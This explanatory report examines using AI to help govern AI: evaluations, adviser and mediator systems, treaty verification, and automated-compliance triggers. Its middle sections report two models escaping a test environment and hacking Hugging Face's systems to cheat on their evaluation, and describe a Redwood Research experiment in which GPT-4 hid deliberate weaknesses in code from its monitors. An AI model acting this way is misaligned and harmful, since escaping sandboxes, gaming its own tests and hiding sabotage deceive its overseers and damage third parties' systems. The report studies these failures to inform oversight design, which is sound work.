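# Using advanced AI to help govern advanced AI, and why governments might resist it

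## What it means to use AI to govern AI

Using AI to govern AI means giving AI systems some of the work that governments, and the bodies that serve them, do to control how AI is developed and used. This work ranges from testing a new chatbot for safety to drafting a treaty. Some proposals would have AI systems read and sort material for officials. Others would have them advise ministers, and a few would let a system apply a rule by itself.

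This report uses four technical terms. A *model* is the program at the core of an AI product. Engineers produce it by *training*, which means feeding it huge amounts of text, code or images while an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the output comes close to what they want. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, so even its developer has to test it to find out what it can do. An *agent* is a model that works through many steps towards a goal, with access to software such as a web browser and without a person prompting each step. An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model. NIST, the US standards institute, says the purpose of evaluations is to assess and compare how models perform on different tasks.

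### The tasks of governing AI

*Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of research in the field, counts norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions among the systems that govern AI. The policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance* that governance, at least today, is "about humans deciding stuff", often with the help of technology. This decision-making consists of six tasks, all of which people in government already do.

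- Noticing risks. Someone has to keep track of what models can do and what has gone wrong. In November 2026 the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose models, presented a stocktake of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.
- Making rules. Legislators and agencies decide what developers owe the public. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, unveiled recommendations on 18 November 2026 under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors, as Random Lengths News reported in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).
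- Testing models. The US government's testing centre, a small unit of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, when all five major US developers had agreed to give it access before release. The count comes from the department, by way of Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.
- Checking compliance. Here an official compares what a company does with what a rule demands. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and if the answers fall short it can go on to evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq explains in *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.
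- Enforcing. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover. California's recommendations include a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.
- Negotiating between states. Finland and Norway lead an initiative, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU backs it, but Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Washington opposes international regulation.

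A *governance tool* is an AI system used for any of these tasks. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, proposes forecasting systems to spot trouble early, negotiation systems to search for terms every party can accept, and verification systems to check whether states keep a treaty. Brundage adds simulators, which would model how people and AI systems might behave in unprecedented situations. He notes that AI companies already use models at large scale to watch for misuse of other models, but he calls the advising, mediating and simulating uses "quite speculative right now".

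### Three degrees of reliance

Governments can use AI lightly or heavily for the same task, and the review of a new model before its release shows how much the difference matters. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, sets up a voluntary review of this kind. A developer can ask the federal government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking and cyber-defence abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with the government to select those partners. The order does not require developers to obtain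 a licence before release.

The order puts a human official in charge of the determination. It is a separate question how much of the underlying work AI should do during those 30 days, and one can imagine three levels of involvement.

The first case is *AI as a tool*, in which staff at the testing agency choose the abilities to look for, such as breaking into a power company's network. The tool writes hundreds of variations on the exercise, runs the new model through them and searches the logs for suspicious steps. Searching the logs is useful because a test that looks only at the outcome can miss what an agent did on the way. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gives the example of an agent that may book a flight correctly despite making a huge mistake in an earlier step. Officials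 still decide what to test for, whether a flagged step is a real danger, when they have tested enough, and whether the model crosses the threshold.

Even here, regulators can lose control of some judgements. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that a safety claim rests on choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She objects that developers make those choices without having to disclose them. A regulator whose software comes with a default stopping rule could make the same choices without noticing.

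An *adviser AI* goes further by giving officials forecasts and recommendations, but it has no authority to decide. In the same review, it would read all the test results, estimate how likely criminals are to misuse the model in the months after release, and recommend that the director designate the model. It might also list hospitals and utilities that should get early access to repair their systems. The director no longer puts the evidence together, but can accept the advice, reject it or send it back with questions, and is still accountable for the result. Brundage sees advantages in such advice, including a guard against groupthink and the option of using more computing power for the decisions with the highest stakes. A *mediator AI*, which takes confidential information from several parties and proposes an agreement, also belongs at this degree as long as every party is free to refuse.

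An AI system has *delegated authority* when humans have given it the power to make a binding decision. The system would now compare the results with the threshold, and its designation would take effect without anyone signing it. Under the American order this would have modest consequences, since the developer takes part by choice. Under a regime with a shutdown power like the one proposed in California, the same delegation could stop a product that millions of people use. Instead of deciding the case, officials set the threshold, define which models the system may rule on, provide for appeals, and keep or give away the means to overrule it. Forethought raises the possibility that "sufficiently robust" AI systems might enforce certain treaty provisions.

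The line between advice and delegation is less clear in practice than on paper. A director who has 30 days, a small staff and a recommendation that nobody in the office can reconstruct can legally reject it but has little basis for doing so. To find out how much a government has delegated to AI, one would have to look at how often its officials depart from the AI's advice, and whether they could give their own reasons when they follow it.

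### Why the question arises now

Governments have supervised complicated industries before without using machines to do it, but one difference with AI is how few people do the supervising. When the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, the unit responsible for applying them to the most advanced developers had 36 people, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish account published by Dagens PS in the same weeks, gives about 35 and says the job will probably take more than 150. A Commission official told Dagens PS that the whole AI Office had about 145 people, while *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, in The New Indian Express, gave around 125 in October.

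Washington's testing centre is short of money and leadership. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. At that point it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

These figures do not by themselves justify automation, because a government can increase a small budget. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to do so. Hiring is slower to fix, because regulators need the same people that AI companies want. The EU's rigid pay scales compete badly with what those companies offer, according to Dagens PS.

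The other change is that AI systems now act in numbers and at speeds that people cannot follow by hand, and more staff would help less with that. Brundage points out that a developer can run a great many copies of a model it has trained. Agents also do not wait for a person between steps. Kapoor's point about the flight booking applies to every copy, so someone has to go through all of its steps to judge what it did. Software has to do the first reading of a record like that. According to Stan, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a secure test environment in July 2026 and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. The incident does not show whether an AI reader would have caught the break-in as it happened, or whether that reader should have been allowed to act on what it found.

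Governments also struggle to make rules quickly enough. In *The AI power paradox*, Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer (2023) observed that the EU's rules for internet platforms had taken a decade or more to arrive, and predicted that AI would make it almost impossible for governments to write relevant rules at a reasonable pace. They proposed creating new institutions and giving regulators direct access to the leading models. They did not propose that AI do the regulating, an idea that came later in response to the same problem.

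### Discretion and control

A government that adopts governance tools may have to give up either of two things, and arguments about why governments might resist are mistaken when they confuse the two.

Using AI to govern AI could reduce a government's discretion or its control. *Discretion* is an official's freedom to weigh a case and decide it. A government gives up discretion when it lets a machine's judgement replace its own, either openly, by delegating authority, or gradually, when nobody contests the machine's advice. *Control* is a government's power to decide who may examine its conduct or the companies it protects, and who may contradict its findings. It gives up control when it lets an outside body check it, such as an international inspectorate, a rival state or an independent auditor. AI could let such bodies check things they cannot check today. For example, a small inspectorate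 could read records that once needed hundreds of analysts. Forethought also suggests AI arms inspectors that states could trust not to leak what they see, which would weaken one of the standard reasons for keeping inspectors out.

A state can give up discretion or control without giving up both. If the NSA let an AI system grade models inside its own classified laboratory, it would lose discretion but keep full control. If a government admitted foreign inspectors who used AI only to sort documents, it would lose some control but still decide for itself how to respond to their findings. An AI system with the power to enforce a treaty would require a state to give up both, so it would probably meet the most opposition.

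The dispute over the American review is about control and hardly touches on the use of machines. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. She would bring in federally funded research centres as assessors but leave final authorisation with federal agencies, which would loosen the government's control slightly without reducing its discretion. The administration has moved the other way. It finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would go to work under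 White House officials, one of whom blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that politics will affect the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

Control matters between allies too. After US export-control orders, the EU waited months to test Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and better testing software would not have shortened the wait. An EU official admitted that such a delay could happen again.

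The two kinds of resistance call for different answers. An official who will not defer to a machine may worry that it is wrong, that its reasons are obscure, or that nobody will be held accountable for its mistakes. A long record of accurate, well-explained advice would address at least part of that worry. The same record would not reassure a government that does not want oversight, because it has more to lose from a better checker.

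People take four positions on these choices. Some researchers think AI can do much of the work of governing AI, and some would write rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with them. Others predict that governments will adopt the tools late or not at all, and others think governments are right to keep decisions in human hands. The four groups disagree about whether the tools work, whether officials and rival states can trust them, whether governments will adopt them, and whether they will arrive before they are needed.

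## The case that AI can do much of the work of governing AI

Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent safety audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). He cautiously argues that using AI will make governing AI easier than it would otherwise be, but he does not say by how much. He rejects the slogan that good people with AI will always beat bad people with AI, because it assumes too much about how attackers and defenders compare. Software also cannot solve every problem that software creates. If AI made biological weapons easier to build, better vaccine design would not help unless someone could distribute the vaccine before the disease spread, so buildings would still need ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps. He gives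 three reasons to expect AI to help within those limits.

### Work that AI already does

Brundage's first reason is that AI companies already use AI to make AI safer. Models watch for misuse, point out flaws in another model's reasoning, and grade a new model's answers during training. Monitoring and grading are routine, while other uses, such as automating safety research, are more speculative. Models also help protect computer systems. When he wrote, Brundage could cite at least one documented case of language models helping to find weaknesses in real software.

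His example closest to a regulator's work is OpenAI's investigation of several disinformation campaigns. The company's security staff used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise what the hostile accounts had written, and reported that this let them process large datasets with few people. An official searching a developer's logs has much the same task.

Brundage treats these cases as a proof of concept because he sees no reason why AI could help with safety and security but not with the rest of governance. But a company that monitors its own service already has the records and writes its own rules. A regulator has to obtain the records first, and then often has to judge whether a safeguard was legally adequate, which later events may never confirm or refute. The cases are therefore better evidence that AI can read and sort material for officials than that it can reach conclusions for them.

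### How much review a training budget would buy

The second reason is that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so many copies of older models can already be running by the time a developer finishes the first model of a new generation. As Brundage puts it, "old AIs can gang up on new AIs" to look for the smallest sign of danger.

A rough calculation shows how large the gap is. Engineers measure text in *tokens*, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. They usually estimate that training takes 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (adjustable internal numbers) the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Running the finished model takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes three times as many per token because it also has to work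 backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

Suppose that a new model has a trillion active parameters (N = 10¹²) and learns from 20 trillion tokens (D = 2 × 10¹³).

- Training takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.
- At 2 × 10¹² operations per token, the same computing would pay a model of equal size to process 6 × 10¹³ tokens.
- That is enough for 60 million reviews of a million tokens each.

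A person who reads 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for one such review. If the 36 people in the European Commission's unit for advanced models did nothing but read full time, they would finish about 1,440 reviews in a year. The number of reviews an AI could do with the computing budget used to train the model hardly depends on the model's size. Model size cancels out of the calculation, so the training budget always covers three times as many tokens as the model learned from. An older reviewer a tenth the size could do 600 million reviews with the same computing budget. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since the formula leaves out later rounds of training and the extra computation needed for very long documents.

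The advantage shrinks once the new model is on sale, because customers rather than testers then determine how much material there is to review, and the developer can run many copies of the model at once. A reviewer of the same size would need roughly as much computing to read everything the new model writes as the model used to write it. A reviewer a tenth the size would need about a tenth as much.

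Brundage adds that his argument works only if people devote a sizable share of the world's computing power to review rather than to uses such as homework help and advertising. He would like more research on how to bring that about. The condition looks easy to meet for tests before release, because even 1% of the training budget in the example would cover 600,000 reviews. Continuous monitoring is more demanding because it takes a share of the computing power that a company could sell to customers, for as long as the model stays on the market.

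Governments could influence that choice. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists steering resources towards safe and beneficial uses among the things governments can do by controlling computing power. Forethought would also try to persuade the company leaders and officials who allocate computing power.

### What many copies can find

Cheap reviews by an older model are useful only if later reviews find what earlier ones missed. If each review has an independent 1% chance of spotting a flaw, 100 reviews have a 63% chance of catching it and 500 have a 99% chance. If the model cannot detect the flaw, even 60 million reviews will not find it.

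Real models fall between these cases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a small 2024 model that solved a set of mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model did not help much, because it tended to fail on the same problems.

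More attempts do eventually solve more problems. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the same small model solved 82.9% of mathematics problems at least once in 100 tries and 98.44% in 10,000. But over the same range, the best automatic method of picking a final answer improved only from 40.50% to 41.41% correct. Today's models are much better at mathematics, so the percentages are dated, but the gap between producing a right answer and recognising one matters for Brundage's argument.

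*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains why the gap persists. When a reliable checker can confirm an answer, one success among thousands of attempts is enough. When copies of the model vote instead, the model's most common answer wins, and if that answer is wrong, more votes make it more certain to win. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) found that extra votes also stopped helping when models judged mathematical solutions. When at most 5% of correct solutions could be wrongly rejected, going from 16 votes to 64 lowered the share of wrong solutions that one model caught from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set of problems and left it at 35.6% on another.

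How much AI can help with governance therefore depends largely on whether someone can confirm its findings. Suppose that thousands of copies of an older model try to make a new model break into a practice network. If one attempt succeeds, testers can repeat it, and it does not matter that the others failed. It is much harder to confirm whether a model hid its intentions during a test. If the older model usually judges such behaviour innocent, most of a million copies will too, so a vote among them will not correct the error.

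False alarms set another limit. Iyengar's paper gives a formula for the proportion of accepted reports that are real. Let p be the share of reports that describe a real flaw, t the share of real flaws that a checker accepts, and f the share of false reports that it accepts. The proportion is then tp / (tp + f(1 − p)), however many reports there are. If one report in a thousand is real, and the checker accepts 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, only about 8% of what it accepts is real. A small office could cope with a dozen reports for each real flaw, but if all 60 million reviews produced a report, the checker would send officials more than 650,000. When testers can repeat every accepted finding, f falls to zero and officials receive no false reports.

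Using models from several companies should help, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it underrated those more accurate than itself, because it marked down correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. An older model reviewing a newer one is usually the less accurate of the two, so it may object to sound work and overlook the mistakes they share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve, and warned that people may come to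 rely on AI oversight just as this happens.

Brundage proposes training some models as specialists, for example in detecting deception, and letting them think for much longer about each case. A specialist might then outperform a more capable general model in the specialist's field.

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, adds in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that checking an argument is often easier than finding it. A weaker model could question a stronger one and ask for evidence for each step. He cites an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which GPT-4 tried to hide deliberate weaknesses in computer code while the researchers tested ways to keep them out. The researchers made progress but did not keep out every weakness. Methods like these improve the weaker model's chance of catching a problem in each review, and running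 many cheap reviews can raise the overall chance further.

### Tools for deciding and agreeing

Brundage's third reason is that AI can improve people's decisions, and he focuses mostly on mediators. Negotiations often fail because finding a deal takes too long or because each side hides what it knows. Both sides could confide in a mediator AI, which would look for the best compromise by criteria they had agreed on beforehand. He imagines legislators from opposing parties using one to settle how to respond to job losses from AI, or governments using one to reach an agreement on AI safety. The low cost of running models helps here too, because each side could have its own AI systems test the mediator extensively before trusting it.

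Brundage thinks simulators would be most useful when they produced a scenario that contradicted officials' assumptions. He expects the underlying abilities to arrive in time, but doubts that anyone will have worked out how these tools should behave or run convincing pilots, because nobody treats them as urgent.

In Forethought's paper on AI tools, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt divide the most promising tools into three clusters. *Epistemic* tools help people understand what is happening and what may come next, *coordination* tools help groups reach agreements and keep them, and *risk-targeted* tools deal with particular dangers. The clusters match the order in which a society would handle a threat, first noticing it, then agreeing on a plan, and then carrying it out.

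Forecasting systems belong to the epistemic cluster. To build one, developers would collect dated records, ask a model about events after a certain date, and adjust it according to how accurate its answers were. But existing models have usually already read about major events. In a podcast discussion of the paper, Vaintrob suggests using obscure events instead, such as developments in a small town.

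Shulman points to the harder problem of testing predictions about large events. A developer can test a million predictions about a million workers, but there is only one world economy, and a model that learns in training that 2008 brought a recession has also learned something about unemployment that year. A system could therefore predict small, frequent events very well and still be unproven on the rare, large ones that matter most to governments.

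One coordination tool Vaintrob sketches is negotiation between AI delegates. Today a new proposal takes so much time that diplomats limit the number of parties and start over only a few times. Each party would instead have an AI delegate informed of what the party wants and is willing to reveal. The delegates would work through a huge number of possible packages, drop any that one of them rejected, and bring the best to their human principals, who could still refuse. Deals could also cover more issues, which the parties could trade against one another.

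A related tool would check whether the parties to a treaty comply with it. Suppose one state wants to prove to another that it is not using its data centres for anything the treaty forbids, without revealing what it does use them for. The other state would supply an AI system that it trusts. The system would examine the confidential records, report only whether the first state was complying, and then be reset to how it was before it saw them. Both states would need proof that the system did exactly this and had no hidden way to send out other information.

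Evaluators already use a more modest version of this selective secrecy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests in which an evaluator and a developer keep their material from each other. In one confidential biosecurity test, the secure computation took just over a minute. Researchers at Google DeepMind said of another such arrangement that Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, and they thought this guarantee would matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. These cases show that an evaluator can test a developer's model without revealing its questions, but not yet that rivals would accept an AI system's report of what happens inside a data centre.

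The risk-targeted cluster includes tools that would do AI safety research. Training changes a model's parameters in whatever way improves its score, regardless of other effects on its behaviour. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI systems could predict how each possible change would affect the model's safety, so that developers could choose better ones. This would take an enormous amount of analysis, but the two researchers expect AI to make analysis abundant enough that plans which now look absurdly laborious become feasible.

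Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think some of these tools could do harm. Better coordination could help a small clique take power and keep it. A tool that let people make binding commitments could also let them make credible threats, which could set off a race to extort others.

### Shulman's honest adviser

Shulman thinks an adviser AI could do more. He begins his argument in the 80,000 Hours interview by noting that governing is mostly mental work. Officials, scientists, journalists and voters gather facts and predict consequences, and he expects AI to affect this kind of work most.

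He adds that the evidence on many disputed questions supports a best estimate, even though nobody can be certain. If a fair reading of the evidence gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, people who find it convenient treat it as proven and their opponents treat it as false. Some forecasters are much more accurate than others, which suggests that these questions have answers, but politicians struggle to identify the better ones. An AI adviser with a long record of accurate predictions would give politicians an estimate that neither side had distorted.

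He expects leaders to listen because an accurate adviser would show them which policies help them win elections or stay in power. It could also trace a decision through the bureaucracy and identify the office holding it up. No leader today has enough trusted experts to do that everywhere.

Shulman uses COVID-19 as an example and puts its damage at more than $10 trillion. If a pandemic that bad had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $100 billion a year, and he thinks it would have been worth spending about that much on prevention. AI advisers would have told governments so in advance, and money for disease surveillance might have let doctors in Wuhan identify the new virus sooner. Local officials there may have held back bad news to protect their careers. National leaders with their own AI adviser would have seen how much an uncontrolled outbreak could harm the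 country and the ruling party, and local officials could have pointed to the AI's advice when they raised the alarm.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prevented others from testing for the virus while it developed its own test, which failed. Shulman says an adviser would have shown the president how the delay threatened his re-election and what would happen if he overruled the agency. It would also have recommended far more money for Operation Warp Speed, which paid to mass-produce vaccines before their trials had finished. Shulman thinks ten times the extra spending, or more, would have been worthwhile. He says European governments that haggled over vaccine prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

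President Trump wanted a Covid vaccine before the 2020 election. An AI adviser would have told him that the timetable was too slow and recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. It would then have listed the obstacles, including committees that went home for the weekend when they could have decided three days earlier.

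The adviser in this story mostly contributes credible advice about which experts to believe, rather than new discoveries. Shulman says that the people who understood vaccines best were more likely to believe that they could come quickly. The example is also favourable, since a fast vaccine served both the public's interest and Trump's interest in re-election. An adviser that helps a leader stay in power would be just as useful to him when his interests and the public's diverge.

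Shulman himself raises a further problem, that an AI advising on AI policy may favor its developer. If an official asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommends rules that suit OpenAI, the official has good reason to doubt the advice. Outsiders would have to test the adviser for hidden loyalties, which Shulman considers a hard technical problem. He also suggests a political remedy, in which rival groups build their own advisers.

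Shulman predicts that those advisers would agree. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each train a model to predict events accurately, or take an existing one. They would then use *interpretability* methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to find what the model represents as true rather than what people like to hear. He expects all such models to give the same answers, much as scientists of different religions agree about dinosaurs and plate tectonics. Voters would not have to understand the models, because they could see that political enemies had got the same result. A newspaper could report each party's claims and then the answers from the truth-tracking AI systems.

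Kim and colleagues' findings on shared errors weaken this claim but do not refute it. In their data, a model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Agreement between rival advisers would be good evidence against a partisan bias, because the left and the right would be unlikely to build in the same one. It would be weaker evidence that the answer was true, because rival AI developers draw on much of the same text. Scoring forecasts against later events would help to separate truth from shared error, but for the largest questions there are few events to score.

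### Politics as a contest for power

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, raised the objection that politics is about power as well as knowledge. The Democrats were less keen on a rapid vaccine while they were campaigning against Trump, and Wiblin asked whether they might have used an excellent AI adviser to find ways to delay it until after the election. On this view, better advice makes every side more effective at getting what it already wants, including sides that want to do damage.

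Shulman replies that the people who need to listen are mostly those who already hold power. A president needs an AI system that his own people have built or checked, and he can then change what the government does without persuading the whole country to trust the system.

Shulman argues that opponents who sabotage good policy succeed largely because voters blame the wrong people. He recalls accusations that Republicans in Congress obstructed Barack Obama's government and then campaigned against the gridlock. If voters could ask an honest adviser who had caused a failure, and which party would leave them better off in four years, politicians who used this tactic would lose votes. He thinks that even 5% of voters switching sides because of such answers could have an enormous effect.

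This part of the reply depends on voters wanting honest answers, and Shulman admits that the evidence is mixed. Few people would pay for a service that openly promised to lie to them, but many prefer news that confirms what they believe, and they might ask an AI system to keep them from doubting their convictions. A regime could use AI to make its officials more loyal, until its leaders lost touch with reality. Shulman expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better.

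Even if he is right, honest advice would help most with conflicts that last because people misunderstand their situation, and less with those where the parties understand it well but want different things. For example, a government that turns away foreign inspectors may already know what they would find.

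## The case for rules that start when AI can handle compliance

AI rules usually require developers to run the tests, keep the records and write the reports, so companies already do much of the work of governing AI. If AI made that work cheap, one of the main objections to regulation, its cost, would weaken. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose laws that take effect only once AI has made compliance cheap. Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, worries most about regulating too late, while Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, worries most about regulating too early.

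*Automated compliance* refers to AI doing the work that a regulation requires of the firms it covers. At any given moment, more safety costs companies more money, so lawmakers have to trade safety off against innovation. But as AI improves, the cost of reaching the same level of safety falls, so a rule that is too expensive this year may be worth having in three years.

Compliance costs today can be large. California estimated that companies would initially spend about $55 billion to comply with its consumer privacy law. Small firms have the most trouble. In a podcast discussion of the proposal, *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Frazier said that updating a privacy policy can cost a start-up $5,000 in legal fees, when start-ups typically spend about $55,000 a month in total.

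Lawmakers have tried to spare small firms by regulating only models that took a great deal of computing power to train. California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. O'Keefe expects such thresholds to work less well over time, because computing gets cheaper and newer models can make up for less training by reasoning longer about each question. Automated compliance would lower compliance costs for firms of all sizes.

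### Which costs would fall

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over a growing share of the work people do at a computer. On the technical side, this includes attacking a model to find its weaknesses (*red-teaming*), running safety evaluations, explaining how a model reaches its decisions, and much of cybersecurity. On the legal side, AI could track changes in the law, turn them into company procedures, file transparency reports, train staff and answer regulators' letters.

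They expect other costs to stay high:

- Physical work, such as guarding a data centre.
- Work that a rule reserves for people. If a law requires human red-teaming, software cannot do it, although it might help the humans work faster.
- Waiting. A law might forbid a developer to release a model's parameters for six months so that society can prepare. O'Keefe suggests that with AI's help three months might bring the same safety benefit, but the company would still have to wait.
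- Opportunity costs, meaning what a company would have earned by putting its money and staff to their most productive use.

In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm predicts that most regulations will soon impose practically no compliance burden. He goes through the EU AI Act and argues that AI could do all or part of every task the Act imposes. For systems classed as high-risk, developers have to describe the purpose and design, assess the training data for bias, and write instructions for users. Language models are good at this kind of summarising and drafting, and could also produce training videos for staff. Ohm thinks cybersecurity will still need human experts for now, and that no machine can replace a board review or a public consultation.

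This prediction depends on a narrow definition of compliance costs. Ohm counts the effort of understanding a law and documenting compliance, but not the cost of changing what a company does. If a city banned facial recognition, he would not count the cost of dismantling the cameras and finding another way to investigate crimes. O'Keefe and Frazier include the cost of re-engineering a product, and they expect more costs to remain after automation than he does.

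Ohm also describes a case in which AI's abilities changed what the law required. German copyright law lets people collect online images for data analysis unless the owner objects in "machine readable" form. A trial court in Hamburg held that ordinary written terms of service could qualify, because language models can now read them. The ruling shows that when AI makes a duty easier to meet, courts may expect more of companies. Ohm fears that legislators may likewise write laws too complicated for people to understand once machines handle compliance.

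He answers doubts about AI's reliability by arguing that if AI makes too many mistakes for routine compliance work, it certainly needs regulating. That may be a good reason to regulate AI, but companies would then have to comply at today's prices, so his claim about cost would fail.

### How the trigger works

Lawmakers could regulate now and hope that compliance gets cheaper. This worked with the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, which turned out to be cheaper to comply with than expected, largely because the cost of renewable energy kept falling. But if AI improved more slowly than lawmakers hoped, companies would have to pay the full cost of compliance.

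An *automatability trigger* is a clause that makes a rule take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, present it as a trade in which supporters of regulation agree to wait and opponents commit to a law that will start when AI reaches a stated level. Frazier compares it to existing "sunrise clauses", such as a provision that delays a privacy law until the state has set up and staffed a privacy agency.

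Their sample law would fine anyone who exported certain models without authorisation. It covers models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that would help a person without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen, either by raising the chance of success by 50% or by halving the cost. Human experts do most of the testing for this ability today, which a small developer may not be able to afford. The law would therefore start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce, using "reasonable discretion", determined that an automated system existed which met four conditions:

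- It can tell whether the law covers a particular model.
- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of models outside the law and misses no more than 1% of those inside it.
- Every firm subject to the law can get it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily interpret and review.

All the numbers are placeholders for legislators to change. Legislators would also have to decide whether firms must use the tool and whether to subsidise it.

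The second condition would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the tool missed no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to see it catch all of about 300 models known to be dangerous (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That many may not exist unless someone builds them for testing. The secretary could accept weaker evidence, but the 1% would then be largely a matter of judgement. O'Keefe and Frazier admit that measuring how much AI reduces compliance costs will be difficult, and that predicting what real firms would save is even harder.

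The paper makes three further recommendations. Regulators could inspect firms less often if the firms properly used an approved tool, or presume that those firms were complying unless evidence showed otherwise. Governments and philanthropists could speed up the tools' development by paying for data and computing power or promising to buy the finished tools. Regulators could also use AI to answer requests for guidance from a company's system almost immediately.

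### Who certifies the tool

The certifier can determine when a law takes effect, and so how much developers pay to comply. Suppose a law requires every developer to file an annual report on safety incidents, which takes 2,000 staff hours. At $150 an hour, the report costs $300,000. The law takes effect once a certified tool can produce the report for $30,000 with no higher error rate than staff. Developers would then pay 90% less than if the law had started immediately.

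Now suppose a company offers a suitable tool for $30,000, but a careful developer would still have staff check the result. If checking takes 400 hours, it adds $60,000, for a total of $90,000. The tool then passes only if the certifier leaves out the cost of checking.

- A *regulator* that wants the law in force can count only the price. The law starts, and developers pay three times what the legislature promised them. A regulator that dislikes the law can count the checking, or never examine the tool at all.
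- An *industry body* would probably count the checking and might go on finding other faults. Its members pay nothing until the law starts, so certification would cost each of them $90,000 a year.
- A *third party*, such as a testing laboratory, could try the tool on old incidents for which it already knew the correct report. If public money pays for the test, the laboratory has little reason to favour either result. If the tool's maker pays, the laboratory's client wants a pass, because the law will create its market.

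Even an impartial laboratory would need the legislature to say what counts as an error and whether checking the reports counts. Staff and software might each make mistakes in 4% of reports, but software that left out serious incidents would be much worse than staff who got dates wrong.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a government opposed to regulation could delay certification for a long time under their sample clause, and say that legislators could add a duty to decide. On the podcast, Frazier also suggested a deadline, perhaps 18 months or three years away, when the law would take effect even without a tool. In the example, the deadline would reverse developers' incentives, because a developer saves $90,000 a year before the deadline if nobody certifies a tool, but pays $210,000 a year more afterwards if no tool exists.

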